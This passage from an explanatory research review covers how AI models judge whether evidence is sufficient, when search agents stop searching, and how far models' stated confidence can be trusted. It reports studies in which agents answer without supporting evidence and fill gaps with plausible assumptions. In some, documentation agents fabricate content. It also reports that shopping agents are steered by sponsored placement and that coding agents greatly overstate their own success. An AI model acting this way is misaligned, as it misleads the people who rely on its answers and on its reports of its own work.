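| Liver cancer, radiologists' conclusions removed | 181 | 86.19% | 94.51% |
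| Liver cancer, all imaging removed | 181 | 79.01% | 84.62% |

Several conditions that cause abdominal pain share symptoms, and the model could misread findings that were sufficient. One patient had gallstones and acute cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder. The ultrasound showed gallstones and a little fluid around the gallbladder, but no thickening of its wall. The model diagnosed biliary colic, which is pain from gallstones without inflammation. The evidence scored 0.853, which put the case in the top half. The model gave the correct diagnosis in four further consultations with the same ultrasound findings, so repeating the consultation would have exposed this error.

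Repetition helped much less in the mixed-specialty cases, where the model often lacked the medical skill to reach the diagnosis. It was wrong all five times in 31 of the 225 cases with complete repeat runs, and in 23 of those it gave five different wrong diagnoses. For a patient with tuberculosis of the central nervous system, the model obtained a positive tuberculosis test on the spinal fluid in three runs but diagnosed a different wrong disease each time. In the other two runs, it never ordered the test and diagnosed a stroke. Replacing the doctor with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while keeping the small rater raised accuracy in the top half from 55.47% to 86.13%. On the acute cases, replacing the rater with a larger model did not markedly change the ranking. Both results suggest that the doctor's diagnoses limited performance more than the rater's judgments did.

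In the liver cases, the model had to identify the type of cancer from a fixed set of records. With the imaging or the radiologists' conclusions removed, several patients in the top half consistently received the wrong diagnosis across five runs. If a missing scan would distinguish two cancers, the model lacks it in every run and may make the same assumption each time. Agreement between runs indicates that the model is stable, but a model can be stable because it always makes the same guess. Similarly, asking a model five times about the pay-cut file wouldn't reveal whether the worker objected.

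Even the good result with full liver records needs some caution. Of the 181 patients, 156 had hepatocellular carcinoma, the more common of the two cancers, so always giving that diagnosis would have been right 86.2% of the time. Every patient in the top half had that cancer. A simple rule that searched the imaging reports for cancer terms also matched the model's overall accuracy. When the researchers added more patients with the rarer cancer, accuracy in the top half fell to 88.33%.

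### What hiding the answer changes

Qiu and colleagues hide the diagnosis from the rater so that a plausible explanation can't influence the judgement of the evidence. This is sensible, because a model can argue convincingly for a wrong diagnosis, and a rater that sees the argument may judge how well it reads. Their experiments don't fully isolate the benefit of hiding the diagnosis, though. Three of their four comparison methods showed the rater the diagnosis, but none of those three used the five-option scale, so both the scale and the information shown to the rater differed.

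Chen and colleagues report related evidence from NeoQA, which asks about invented events. Four methods that relied on an answer the model had already generated scored between 0.503 and 0.520, barely above chance, while RINSE scored 0.773 without seeing an answer. The model couldn't have remembered the events, yet it remained confident in answers that the passages didn't support. The four methods differ from RINSE in many other ways, so hiding the answer may explain only part of the gap.

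When a rater also sees a proposed answer, it must judge whether the evidence supports that answer. In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) gave GPT-4o a question, a proposed answer and some passages, and asked whether the passages supported the answer, refuted it or were insufficient. On 438 constructed cases, GPT-4o scored 0.728 on a measure that averages performance across the three labels, where 1 is perfect. A small verifier trained for the task scored 0.895. On HaluBench, a collection of more natural answers labelled only as pass or fail, GPT-4o scored 0.739 at detecting the failures and the trained verifier scored only 0.334. A verifier's success on constructed cases is therefore weak evidence that it will catch bad answers in ordinary use.

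Hiding the answer also keeps the rater from detecting conflicts between the answer and the evidence. In the tuberculosis case, a rater shown the positive test could reasonably call the findings sufficient, without being able to tell that the doctor model had diagnosed something else. The gallbladder case had the same problem. Qiu and colleagues accept that the evidence there was sufficient, so the high score was arguably correct even though the diagnosis was wrong.

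It also becomes less clear what the evidence has to be sufficient for. Records can establish that a patient has liver cancer without showing which type. A rater asked whether the findings support "a diagnosis" might give a high score because they support the broader diagnosis of liver cancer.

### Ranking many cases and judging one

In the clinical results, cases with higher scores were more often diagnosed correctly. This doesn't establish that the evidence in any one case was sufficient, because nobody labelled the cases for sufficiency. The researchers only compared each diagnosis with the reference diagnosis, and a model can be right without sufficient evidence. Joren and colleagues' 115 human-labelled cases test sufficiency more directly, but they are all short factual questions.

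A ranking always has a top half, even if every file is missing something important. Removing all the scans from the liver records made the model's diagnoses less accurate in the top half. A low rank is also weak evidence that a file is missing something. Among the common acute conditions, the lower half contained 85 of the 88 misdiagnoses, but the model was still right in 69% of the cases in that half.

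A hospital needs a fixed cut-off to use a score on one patient. Qiu and colleagues warn that a cut-off from one hospital must be tested at another before it is used there. They add rules for deciding which cases go to a clinician, based on how often the accepted diagnoses prove correct. Such rules can limit the error rate across a group of patients without identifying what is missing from a particular record.

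RINSE's results also look less impressive when its score is used to decide whether a model should answer. Chen and colleagues set a cut-off using training data and applied it to twelve models. On average, the share of cases with insufficient evidence that the models answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share of cases with sufficient evidence that they answered also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%.

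A single score also combines many findings, so it can hide one essential gap. A rater could reasonably place the pay-cut file near "fully sufficient" because it covers so much else, even though it has no record of an objection.

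## When search agents stop gathering evidence

After every result, a search agent has to choose between searching again and answering, whereas a model that judges a fixed file can only report whether the evidence is enough. Some agents answer before they have found what they need, and others keep searching long after more searches have stopped helping.

### The value of one more search

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, treat stopping as a sequential decision. At each step, the agent either continues or terminates. If it terminates at step t, it gives an answer y_t to the problem x and earns a reward r(x, y_t) for the quality of that answer. The best policy maximises the expected value of

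γ^t · r(x, y_t)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the reward a little with every step. It follows that the agent should stop once answering now is worth at least γ times what it can expect from continuing.

The expected value of continuing is hard to estimate because it depends on results the agent hasn't seen. This example uses made-up numbers and a fixed penalty per search in place of γ. An agent would be right 20% of the time if it answered now and 80% of the time after one useful result. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each search subtracts 0.05, another search is worth making when it has more than about an 8% chance of returning something useful (0.05 divided by the 0.6 gain in accuracy).

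Suppose there is an even chance that the search tool is broken, and that a working tool returns something useful half the time. The first search has a 25% chance of helping. Each useless result makes it more likely that the tool is broken, so the next search's chance of helping falls to 17% after one useless result, 10% after two and 6% after three. The agent should continue after two useless results and stop after three. Other numbers would give a different stopping point, but each useless result should always make the agent more likely to stop.

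The formula rewards correct answers whether or not the evidence supports them.

### Answering too early

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, used a benchmark called SeekBench to measure how often search agents answer too early. They labelled each search result as clear or unclear and as sufficient or insufficient, and counted evidence as good if it was both clear and sufficient. In 28,493 runs on seven sets of questions, agents trained by reinforcement learning answered without ever reaching good evidence 35.3% of the time, ranging from 22.6% for Search-R1 to 46.1% for DeepResearcher. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered without good evidence in 63.1% of runs.

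An appendix to the same paper puts early answering by the trained agents at 76.5%, using a description close to the definition behind the 35.3% figure. It doesn't explain why the two figures differ. The 35.3% figure is safer to use because the paper defines it precisely and breaks it down by agent.

Even that figure depends on a generous definition of good evidence. GPT-4.1-mini did the large-scale labelling, and its instructions were to judge whether a result answered the search query, not the original question. For example, an agent that wants the birth date of the director of *Parasite* might first search for the director's name. A result that clearly gave the name would count as good evidence even if the agent never found the date. This may partly explain why the trained agents were right only 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence, though that was still much better than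 the 8.4% without it.

Early stopping also affects much stronger models. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated online shops where exactly one product best satisfied each request. In the hardest version, each task had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, with high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90% of episodes when the shop was neutral. *CAVEAT* then added eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, biased rankings and prices that rise late in the purchase. With these in place, the agent stopped on the first page in all 50 episodes and bought a product that met the basic requirements but wasn't the best one.

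The products, their prices and their features were the same in both versions of the shop, so the agent was able to solve the task. It failed because it treated the first page as a fair sample of the rest. "This is the cheapest suitable laptop" is a claim about every laptop in the shop, and a page arranged to favour certain products can't support it. In a separate test, the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 episodes and never bought it. After it, they looked at the product in all 60 and bought it in 48.

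The hard version has only five tasks, and few real shops would use all eight techniques at full strength. But the same behavior appears in coding agents that nobody was trying to steer. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,267 attempts to update software documentation by agents including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In 33.1% of attempts, the agent missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. In 30.1%, it edited the first page that looked right and left other affected pages out of date. Only 6.1% contained fabricated content.

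### Searching for too long

Agents also keep searching after they have found the answer. In one SeekBench run, an agent had to find out who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother*. It retrieved a passage that named the comedian Jack Dee as the winner, but decided that it still had to find the winner and ran more searches before giving his name.

Roh and Han (2026), in *HALT*, found that whether a model searches too long or stops too early can depend on its size. They gave two Qwen2.5 models the same search procedure, with a limit of eight rounds. The 3-billion-parameter model used up its limit on 78–88% of questions, depending on the dataset. The 7-billion-parameter model almost always stopped by itself, but on 51–79% of questions it did so before a separate checker had found support for every fact the question required.

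Training can also encourage redundant searching. *SAAS* (2026) trained a search agent from scratch with a reward only for correct final answers. Its measure of redundant searching rose throughout training and approached 50%, because the reward did not reflect whether each search was necessary. A long search is also a poor sign of thoroughness. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that heavy searching is a symptom of a failing run, and that agents usually stop because they hit a hard limit or have produced an answer.

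### A search tool made to fail

An agent that searches for too long may not realise that its results are useless, or it may realise this and keep searching anyway. To distinguish these explanations, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, recorded an agent's judgement of each result separately from its next action.

The researchers used HotpotQA questions, each with its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which hold the necessary facts. The agent could search, look up a keyword or finish with an answer, and it had eight actions in total. To make the search tool fail, the researchers replaced its results with paragraphs from other questions. They tested six conditions. The tool worked throughout in one, failed throughout in another, recovered after one, two or three failures in three more, and failed from the third result onwards in the last. An agent that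 always gave up early or never gave up would therefore do badly in some conditions.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and used the copy to ask the model whether the latest result was useful or useless. They discarded the one-word reply so it couldn't influence the agent. They used a second copy to ask how likely the agent was to succeed if it continued and how likely if it answered immediately.

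Every model whose judgements were recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most also recognised useful results. Four of the five general-purpose models called a paragraph with the necessary facts useful 77–98% of the time when they first retrieved it, and the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, did so 57% of the time. Search-R1, however, also called 89% of real results useless.

Yet the agents rarely acted on these judgements. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292, and the larger Qwen3-32B answered 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 used up its budget on 282 of 284. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it was right on 114 of the 284, so it often already had the answer.

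The agents' own estimates don't support the general explanation that they kept searching because they expected it to help. Qwen3-8B did overrate its chances of success if it continued, but Qwen2.5-7B overrated its chances if it answered immediately. Llama-3.1-8B estimated that answering was the better choice at 595 points, but answered at only 32 of them.

### Comparing agents at the same step

An agent that answers after many useless results may be responding to the results, or it may be about to run out of steps. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions made after the same number of results:

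Δ = P(answer | every result so far judged useless) − P(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one judged useful)

Suppose two runs have each produced five results. In the first run, the agent judged all five useless. In the second, it judged result 2 useful and results 3 to 5 useless. An agent that acts on its accumulated judgements should be more likely to stop in the first run, which makes Δ positive. An agent that stops at a fixed step or waits for the deadline is equally likely to stop in either run, so its Δ is zero.

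Simply comparing runs with four or five failures to runs with one or two would be misleading, because the runs with more failures have also been going for longer. A simulated agent that always stopped at its sixth action scored +0.50 on that comparison and zero on Δ.

For the four openly downloadable general-purpose models, Δ was slightly negative, from −0.02 to −0.11. A negative value can be reasonable, since an agent that has found something useful has a better reason to answer. The researchers therefore separated the effect of each further "useless" judgement from the effect of having found something useful. In the three smaller models, each further "useless" judgement lowered the chance of answering by 0.01 to 0.02, so these models were no more likely to stop as useless results accumulated.

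### What each remedy changed

The original prompt didn't include the limit of eight actions or the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong. An agent could reasonably keep searching without that information, so Zhang and colleagues tried supplying it in several ways. Each cell in the table shows Δ first, then the share of correct answers averaged over the six conditions.

| Change | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
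|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 / 19.2% | −0.02 / 26.3% | −0.06 / 44.8% | −0.07 / 50.9% |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 / 21.3% | −0.19 / 26.9% | −0.32 / 42.3% | +0.01 / 51.7% |
| Permission and a stated budget | −0.18 / 32.8% | −0.10 / 31.2% | −0.20 / 46.4% | 0.00 / 58.1% |
| Permission and the stopping rule in words | −0.31 / 20.6% | +0.09 / 26.7% | −0.18 / 43.9% | +0.08 / 52.6% |
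| Budget and a price per search | −0.18 / 32.6% | −0.17 / 31.7% | −0.19 / 45.8% | +0.09 / 57.5% |
| Visible running count | −0.24 / 36.0% | −0.14 / 26.6% | −0.15 / 42.6% | not tested |
| Rule enforced by software | +0.33 / 23.7% | +0.37 / 32.8% | +0.33 / 47.4% | +0.33 / 57.2% |

Allowing models to answer from memory barely changed how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B succeeded. It made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but often too early. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions.

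Telling the three smaller models their budget and how many actions remained made them answer more often, but mostly at the last moment. With a failing tool, 51–79% of their answers came on the final action. With the budget doubled to sixteen actions, these models typically waited until the sixteenth and made about twice as many calls, without succeeding more often. The budget still produced good scores, and Qwen2.5-7B did better with it than with the enforced rule. If searches carry no penalty and the deadline is known, models don't lose any correct answers by waiting.

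The researchers also wrote the rule into the prompt, telling the agent to answer after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly followed it, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early no matter what they had judged. When each search deducted 0.05 points, the smaller models still answered at the deadline, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of the evidence.

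The running count is the most informative of the prompt changes. At every step, the agent saw its latest judgement and the number of consecutive useless results, and had to weigh continuing against answering. Δ stayed negative for all three models tested, even though the agent could no longer have lost count. Qwen2.5-7B's success rose sharply because it stopped early in general.

### What the enforced rule does

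Under the enforced rule, the harness carries out the final step. The harness is ordinary software that runs the model's tools and controls which actions the model can take. It counts consecutive "useless" judgements and resets the count after any other reply. When the count reaches five, it removes the search and lookup actions, so the agent can only finish.

This explains why enforcement worked in every model. A prompt can supply the rule, the deadline or the count, but the model still has to use that information to decide when to stop. With enforcement, the harness makes that decision. This guarantees a positive Δ, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so the changes in success and timing are better evidence. Success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four models in the table and Claude Haiku 4.5, and doubling the budget did not move the stopping point.

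The judgements account for more of this gain in some models than in others. The researchers replaced the judgements with a signal that reported "useless" equally often but at random steps. The real judgements beat this signal by 2.1 points for Qwen3-8B, which is most of that model's 2.6-point gain. For Qwen2.5-7B, they beat it by only 1.1 points of a 4.5-point gain, so most of the benefit came from forcing an answer at some point.

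A crude test of whether the result shared enough words with the question worked about as well as the models' judgements. This is unsurprising, since word overlap also picked out unrelated questions in Chen and colleagues' tests. The researchers also tested failures that were harder to spot, where the search returned paragraphs on the right topic that lacked the answer. The models called 76–97% of these useless, and the enforced rule still raised success, although a stated budget did better on one of the two types.

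Ending the search after five failures suits tools that recover quickly or not at all. When the tool recovered after exactly five failures, the rule cut success by about 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B, because it ended the search just before the results became useful.

Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence, without any prompting. Most of its judgements were not saved, so the researchers compared a tool that failed from the start with one that failed from the third result. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start. It still ran out of budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. Enforcement raised its success with a failing tool from 40% to 51%, but the gain across all six conditions was only 2.2 points and was not statistically significant. This model answered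 just 100 questions, so it is too early to say whether stronger models will make the rule unnecessary.

Every forced answer in this experiment comes from memory or from what the agent found before the failures began, so the same rule could produce unsupported conclusions in benefits cases. In those cases, the harness could instead leave "ask the claimant" as the only available action.

### Training a model to stop

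Training could in principle make such rules unnecessary. CaRT trains a model on pairs of nearly identical conversations, one where stopping is right and one where it is wrong. Liu and colleagues built the medical version.

1. GPT-4o simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, covering 1,233 diagnostic problems.
2. Llama-3.1-8B tried to diagnose the patient at each point in the conversation, which gave a success rate for stopping there.
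3. The researchers looked for a single question and answer that raised the success rate by at least 50%, and labelled the conversation up to that point "terminate".
4. They replaced that last exchange with a different one that left the success rate below 30%, and labelled this version "continue".
5. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned from the conversations, labels and explanations.

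The two conversations in each pair have the same length and differ only in the last exchange, so the model can't learn when to stop by counting questions. A model trained the ordinary way, on unpaired examples, seems to have learned to rely on length. In three example conversations, it became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. The model trained on pairs was most likely to stop where a new answer made the diagnosis much easier.

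On 100 held-out problems, CaRT led to more correct diagnoses than stopping after a fixed number of questions equal to CaRT's average. It also outperformed the untrained model and a model given ordinary training. CaRT's advantage was smaller on 200 dermatology cases, a subject outside the training data, but the other two models did worse there than stopping after a fixed number of questions. A version for mathematics also improved accuracy while using less reasoning text.

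The pairs improved the model's decisions more than the written explanations did. In a test on 102 held-out conversations, half of them altered so that stopping was wrong, the untrained model chose correctly 56.7% of the time. Training on pairs alone raised this to 84.9%, but the full method, with explanations included, reached only 66.3%. Liu and colleagues argue that the explanations improved the model's internal representations, because a simple classifier applied to those representations scored higher when training included explanations. This evidence is weak, since the classifier was tested on only about thirty conversations.

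CaRT's labels depend on whether Llama-3.1-8B gets the diagnosis right, so a typical history can be labeled "terminate" because the model guessed well, even when a doctor would still order a test.

Reinforcement learning has had mixed results. In SeekBench, it reduced early answers. Search-R1 had the lowest rate of early answers, but it failed to answer in 18.7% of runs despite reaching good evidence. When Zhang and colleagues gave Search-R1 a failing tool, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and used up its budget on 45%. Longer failures didn't make it more likely to stop. Reasoning before each action didn't help much either. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of failing-tool questions, up from 11%, but it also answered too early on many questions where the tool was about to recover.

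### Controlling the stop from outside

Enforcement can also prevent an agent from stopping too early. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) first tried a prompt that encouraged research agents to draw on ideas from other fields. The agents combined more ideas but still stopped after one shallow pass. An external loop was then used to decide when they could finish. When an agent tried to stop in one run, the loop made it continue because its best candidate had scored too close to the baseline for the difference to be meaningful. These results come from individual logged runs, so they are more useful as examples of the method than as measurements of its effect.

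Li and colleagues found that a milder intervention can work on a strong model. Their harness fixes the shopper's requirements before browsing starts and provides an optional tool with which the agent can justify, from what it has seen in the shop, that its search is complete. On the hard shopping tasks, the harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 0% to 80%, compared with 66.7% for the tool alone and 13.3% for similar advice in the prompt. Each of these figures comes from only fifteen episodes, but the differences are large. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, succeeded only 4.2% of the time with the harness on easier tasks, and 22.9% after training on examples of the same procedure, so training and outside control can complement each other.

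Roh and Han's HALT forces a search to stop once the evidence covers the question. It starts with a list of claims, one for each fact needed to answer the question. If the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born, one claim would cover who directed the film and another when that person was born. After each search, a small trained verifier compares the new sentences with each claim and labels them as a match, a partial match or no match. HALT ends the search when every claim has a match. It controls only the search, unlike code that checks the final answer's content before the agent may finish.

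HALT cut the 3-billion-parameter agent's searching by 20–45% when the claims came from the datasets' annotations, and accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points. A real system wouldn't have those annotations. When a model wrote the claims from the question alone, HALT cut searching by less, but accuracy still didn't drop much.

The same test can keep an agent searching. Roh and Han took 511 HotpotQA questions on which the 7-billion-parameter agent had stopped while some claims still had no match, and made it continue until every claim had one or it reached the limit. Its accuracy rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Only 57% of these questions reached full coverage, so a working system needs a way to handle the rest. In a small trial where the agent had to search all of Wikipedia, HALT confirmed full coverage on just 2.4% of the questions in one dataset, so it saved very little searching.

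## How far a model's confidence in its answer can be trusted

A system could also let a model decide the cases where its confidence is high enough and refer the rest to a person. This needs no list of required facts and works for any kind of question. But it is safe only if the model's confidence is accurate when it is high, because the system then acts without anyone checking.

### The confidence a decision needs

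How much confidence is enough depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a wrong decision on a benefit claim costs 100, in whatever units the office chooses, a referral to a person costs 5, and a right decision costs nothing. If a decision has probability p of being right, acting on it costs 100(1 − p) on average. Acting is therefore cheaper than referring when

100(1 − p) < 5, which means p > 0.95

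In general, the threshold is 1 − R/E, where R is the cost of a referral and E is the cost of an error. The office could act at 75% confidence if an error cost 20, but would need 99.5% if it cost 1,000.

The p in this calculation is the real chance of being right, which may differ from the model's reported confidence. If answers with a reported confidence of 95% are right only 80% of the time, acting on them costs 20 on average instead of 5, and the office would do better to refer them all.

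### Calibration and ranking

In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*). The model gave a probability for each and then tried to settle them. Thirteen turned out to be already solved or badly formulated. Of the other 87, the model solved 9.

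| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved | Gap | Gap × share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 | 0.230 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 | 0.124 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 | 0.107 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.041 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to the expected calibration error (ECE), which is 0.513 before rounding. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

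ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |conf_b − acc_b|

n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Zero is perfect, so an ECE of 0.513 means that the stated probabilities were off by about 51 percentage points on average. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that the result can change with the number of groups, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel out. They prefer the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The model's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every conjecture a 50% chance.

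Yet the forecasts were informative. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few problems would do well to start with those the model rated most likely to be solved. The ability to rank right answers above wrong ones is called discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC, which is how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, the same comparison Chen and colleagues made between sufficient and insufficient cases. The model scored 0.714, where 0.5 is chance.

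Well-calibrated confidence scores can also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. The system in the first section that denies every claim with 90% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all its scores are the same, so they can't help anyone find the wrong denials.

Poor calibration is the easier of the two problems to fix. With enough past results, an office can replace each stated confidence with the accuracy it has observed at that level, but this doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better. Among the conjectures, the model solved only three of the eight it rated at 80–89%, so no cut-off would have left a group that was right 95% of the time. The AUROC is also uncertain, because the model solved only nine conjectures and some of those shared a proof strategy.

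### Five ways to get a score

The simplest method is to have the model write a percentage next to its answer, which adds a few words and works with any model. However, the percentage is itself generated text, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn that it may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. Stated percentages also cluster. In a multiple-choice test by the same researchers, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rated nearly all its answers either near 25%, the right figure for a guess among four options, or between 80% and 100%.

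Token probabilities can measure confidence without the model having to write a number. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model computes a probability for each possible next token as it writes. If the company that runs the model reveals these probabilities, software can average them over the words of the answer with almost no extra computation. But when a model reasons in writing, the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model states it, so the words of the answer look nearly certain. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that a reasoning model's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA questions. Their AUROC was 0.72, the highest of the seven methods compared, so the scores were poor as probabilities but fairly good for ranking. For diagnoses, Qiu and colleagues found that token probability ranked cases less well than a score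 for the sufficiency of the evidence.

A third score, P(True), comes from asking the model about its own answer. The model first answers the question. It then sees the question and answer together with an instruction to judge whether the answer is true, and software reads the probability of "True" as the next word. If ℓ_T and ℓ_F are the raw scores for "True" and "False", then

P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ_F − ℓ_T))

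P(True) takes one more short call and needs access to token probabilities. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced the method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format, and that P(True) gave encouraging results on open-ended ones. They also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before giving one. These predictions carried over partly to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there.

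That early optimism doesn't hold for every model and format. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tested ten openly downloadable models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of 960 questions. It varied the language of the question, the language requested for the answer, and the language of the judging instruction, using six languages for each. Average ECE was between 0.27 and 0.37. Changing only the language of the judging instruction moved ECE by up to 0.04, although the answers were the same. On the two sets with free-text answers, discrimination improved when the answer was in the same language as the question or the judging instruction, but calibration did not. A good result in English is therefore weak evidence about claims in Hindi, even when the model judges them under English instructions.

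Another approach is to run the model several times and measure how often its answers agree. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for the first author's birthday, gave three different wrong dates. Comparing the attempts would have exposed the guess. This takes several full runs per question, and it fails when a model repeats its mistakes. In *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026), which studies agents that issue tool calls such as refunds and database queries, two commercial models produced the identical call in 94–96% of repeats. Agreement had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62 for these models, compared with 0.76 to 0.81 for two others whose answers varied more. Agreement also can't reveal a fact missing from every run, as the liver cancer cases showed.

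Zhao and colleagues propose using a second model's probabilities instead. A smaller open model reads the same material and the proposed action, and software reads its token probabilities in one of two main ways. The first is the probability of "yes" when the second model is asked whether the action is correct. The second is the probability of the specific values in the action, such as the amount of a refund, with a correction for values that would be likely anyway:

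score = log P(action | context and request) − log P(action | context without the request)

If the second model assigns a $25 refund the same probability with or without the customer's request, the score is near zero, and the agent may have filled in the amount as a default. This check takes much less compute than repeating the agent's work because the second model only has to read the action.

When Qwen3-32B judged actions in one experiment, its probability for "yes" had a higher AUROC than the confidence number it wrote on all six datasets, by 0.09 to 0.18 on five of them. A model's probabilities therefore contain information that it loses when it writes a number, which helps explain why stated confidence is a poor measure. On 139 hard programming problems, a large second model reached an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the stated confidence of the model that wrote the code. The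 advantage is usually smaller. Across five other datasets, a smaller second model beat stated confidence by only 0.022.

Zhao and colleagues also report that the method fails on tau2-bench, a test where most errors are omissions. This is a serious weakness for deciding whether evidence is sufficient. If an agent approves the pay-cut claim without asking whether the worker objected, the error is the missing question, and every value in the approval may still be right.

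### Current models on single questions

The 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* answered 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence in each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, where lower is better, both at 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875. Five models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. Larger models generally beat smaller ones from the same family and generation.

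The paper concludes that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The evidence from the top models is weak because the most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, ties with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimal places. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. The models that did worse than random guessing despite reasonable accuracy are better evidence that a model can be accurate but poorly calibrated.

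Fifty of the questions asked about things a person could know only by having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The better models tended to report about 25% confidence on these, and were right somewhat more often than that. Models can therefore report low confidence when they obviously lack the information, but a near miss such as the pay-cut file is a harder test.

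High confidence is reliable for some models on some tasks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, on logical proofs. At the highest confidence level, the error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. A user who relied only on answers given with the highest confidence could have trusted GPT-5.2 but not Gemini 3.1, although their average errors were the same.

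Answering questions about financial documents is closer to the work of a benefits office. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six leading models 41 questions about a synthetic collection of credit memos, committee minutes and company reports, and ran each question three times. When the collection held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 82.9% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.2%. When it also held other documents, accuracy fell to 78.9% and 67.5%. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, so a confidence cut-off would not have removed many errors.

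On an easier quiz about reading charts, GPT-5.6 Sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and was right 97.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% and was right 84.3% of the time. With the costs from the benefits example, acting on all of Gemini's answers would have cost an average of 15.7 per answer, compared with the 2.2 implied by its stated confidence. The same stated confidence can therefore justify acting on one model's answers but not on another's. Small differences in the document test mean little, because an audit found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how the automatic marking was done.

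### Predicting success on longer tasks

At any point in an agent's work, several different next steps may be reasonable. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore defines confidence at step t as the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything the agent has seen so far:

c_t ≈ P(success | history up to step t)

By this standard, current agents are very overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) used 100 programming tasks that each required changes to several files. After the work was finished, the models estimated whether it had succeeded.

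| Model | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Before starting the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 99% on average, which left almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. All three models were best calibrated when the check after the work was adversarial, but they remained overconfident.

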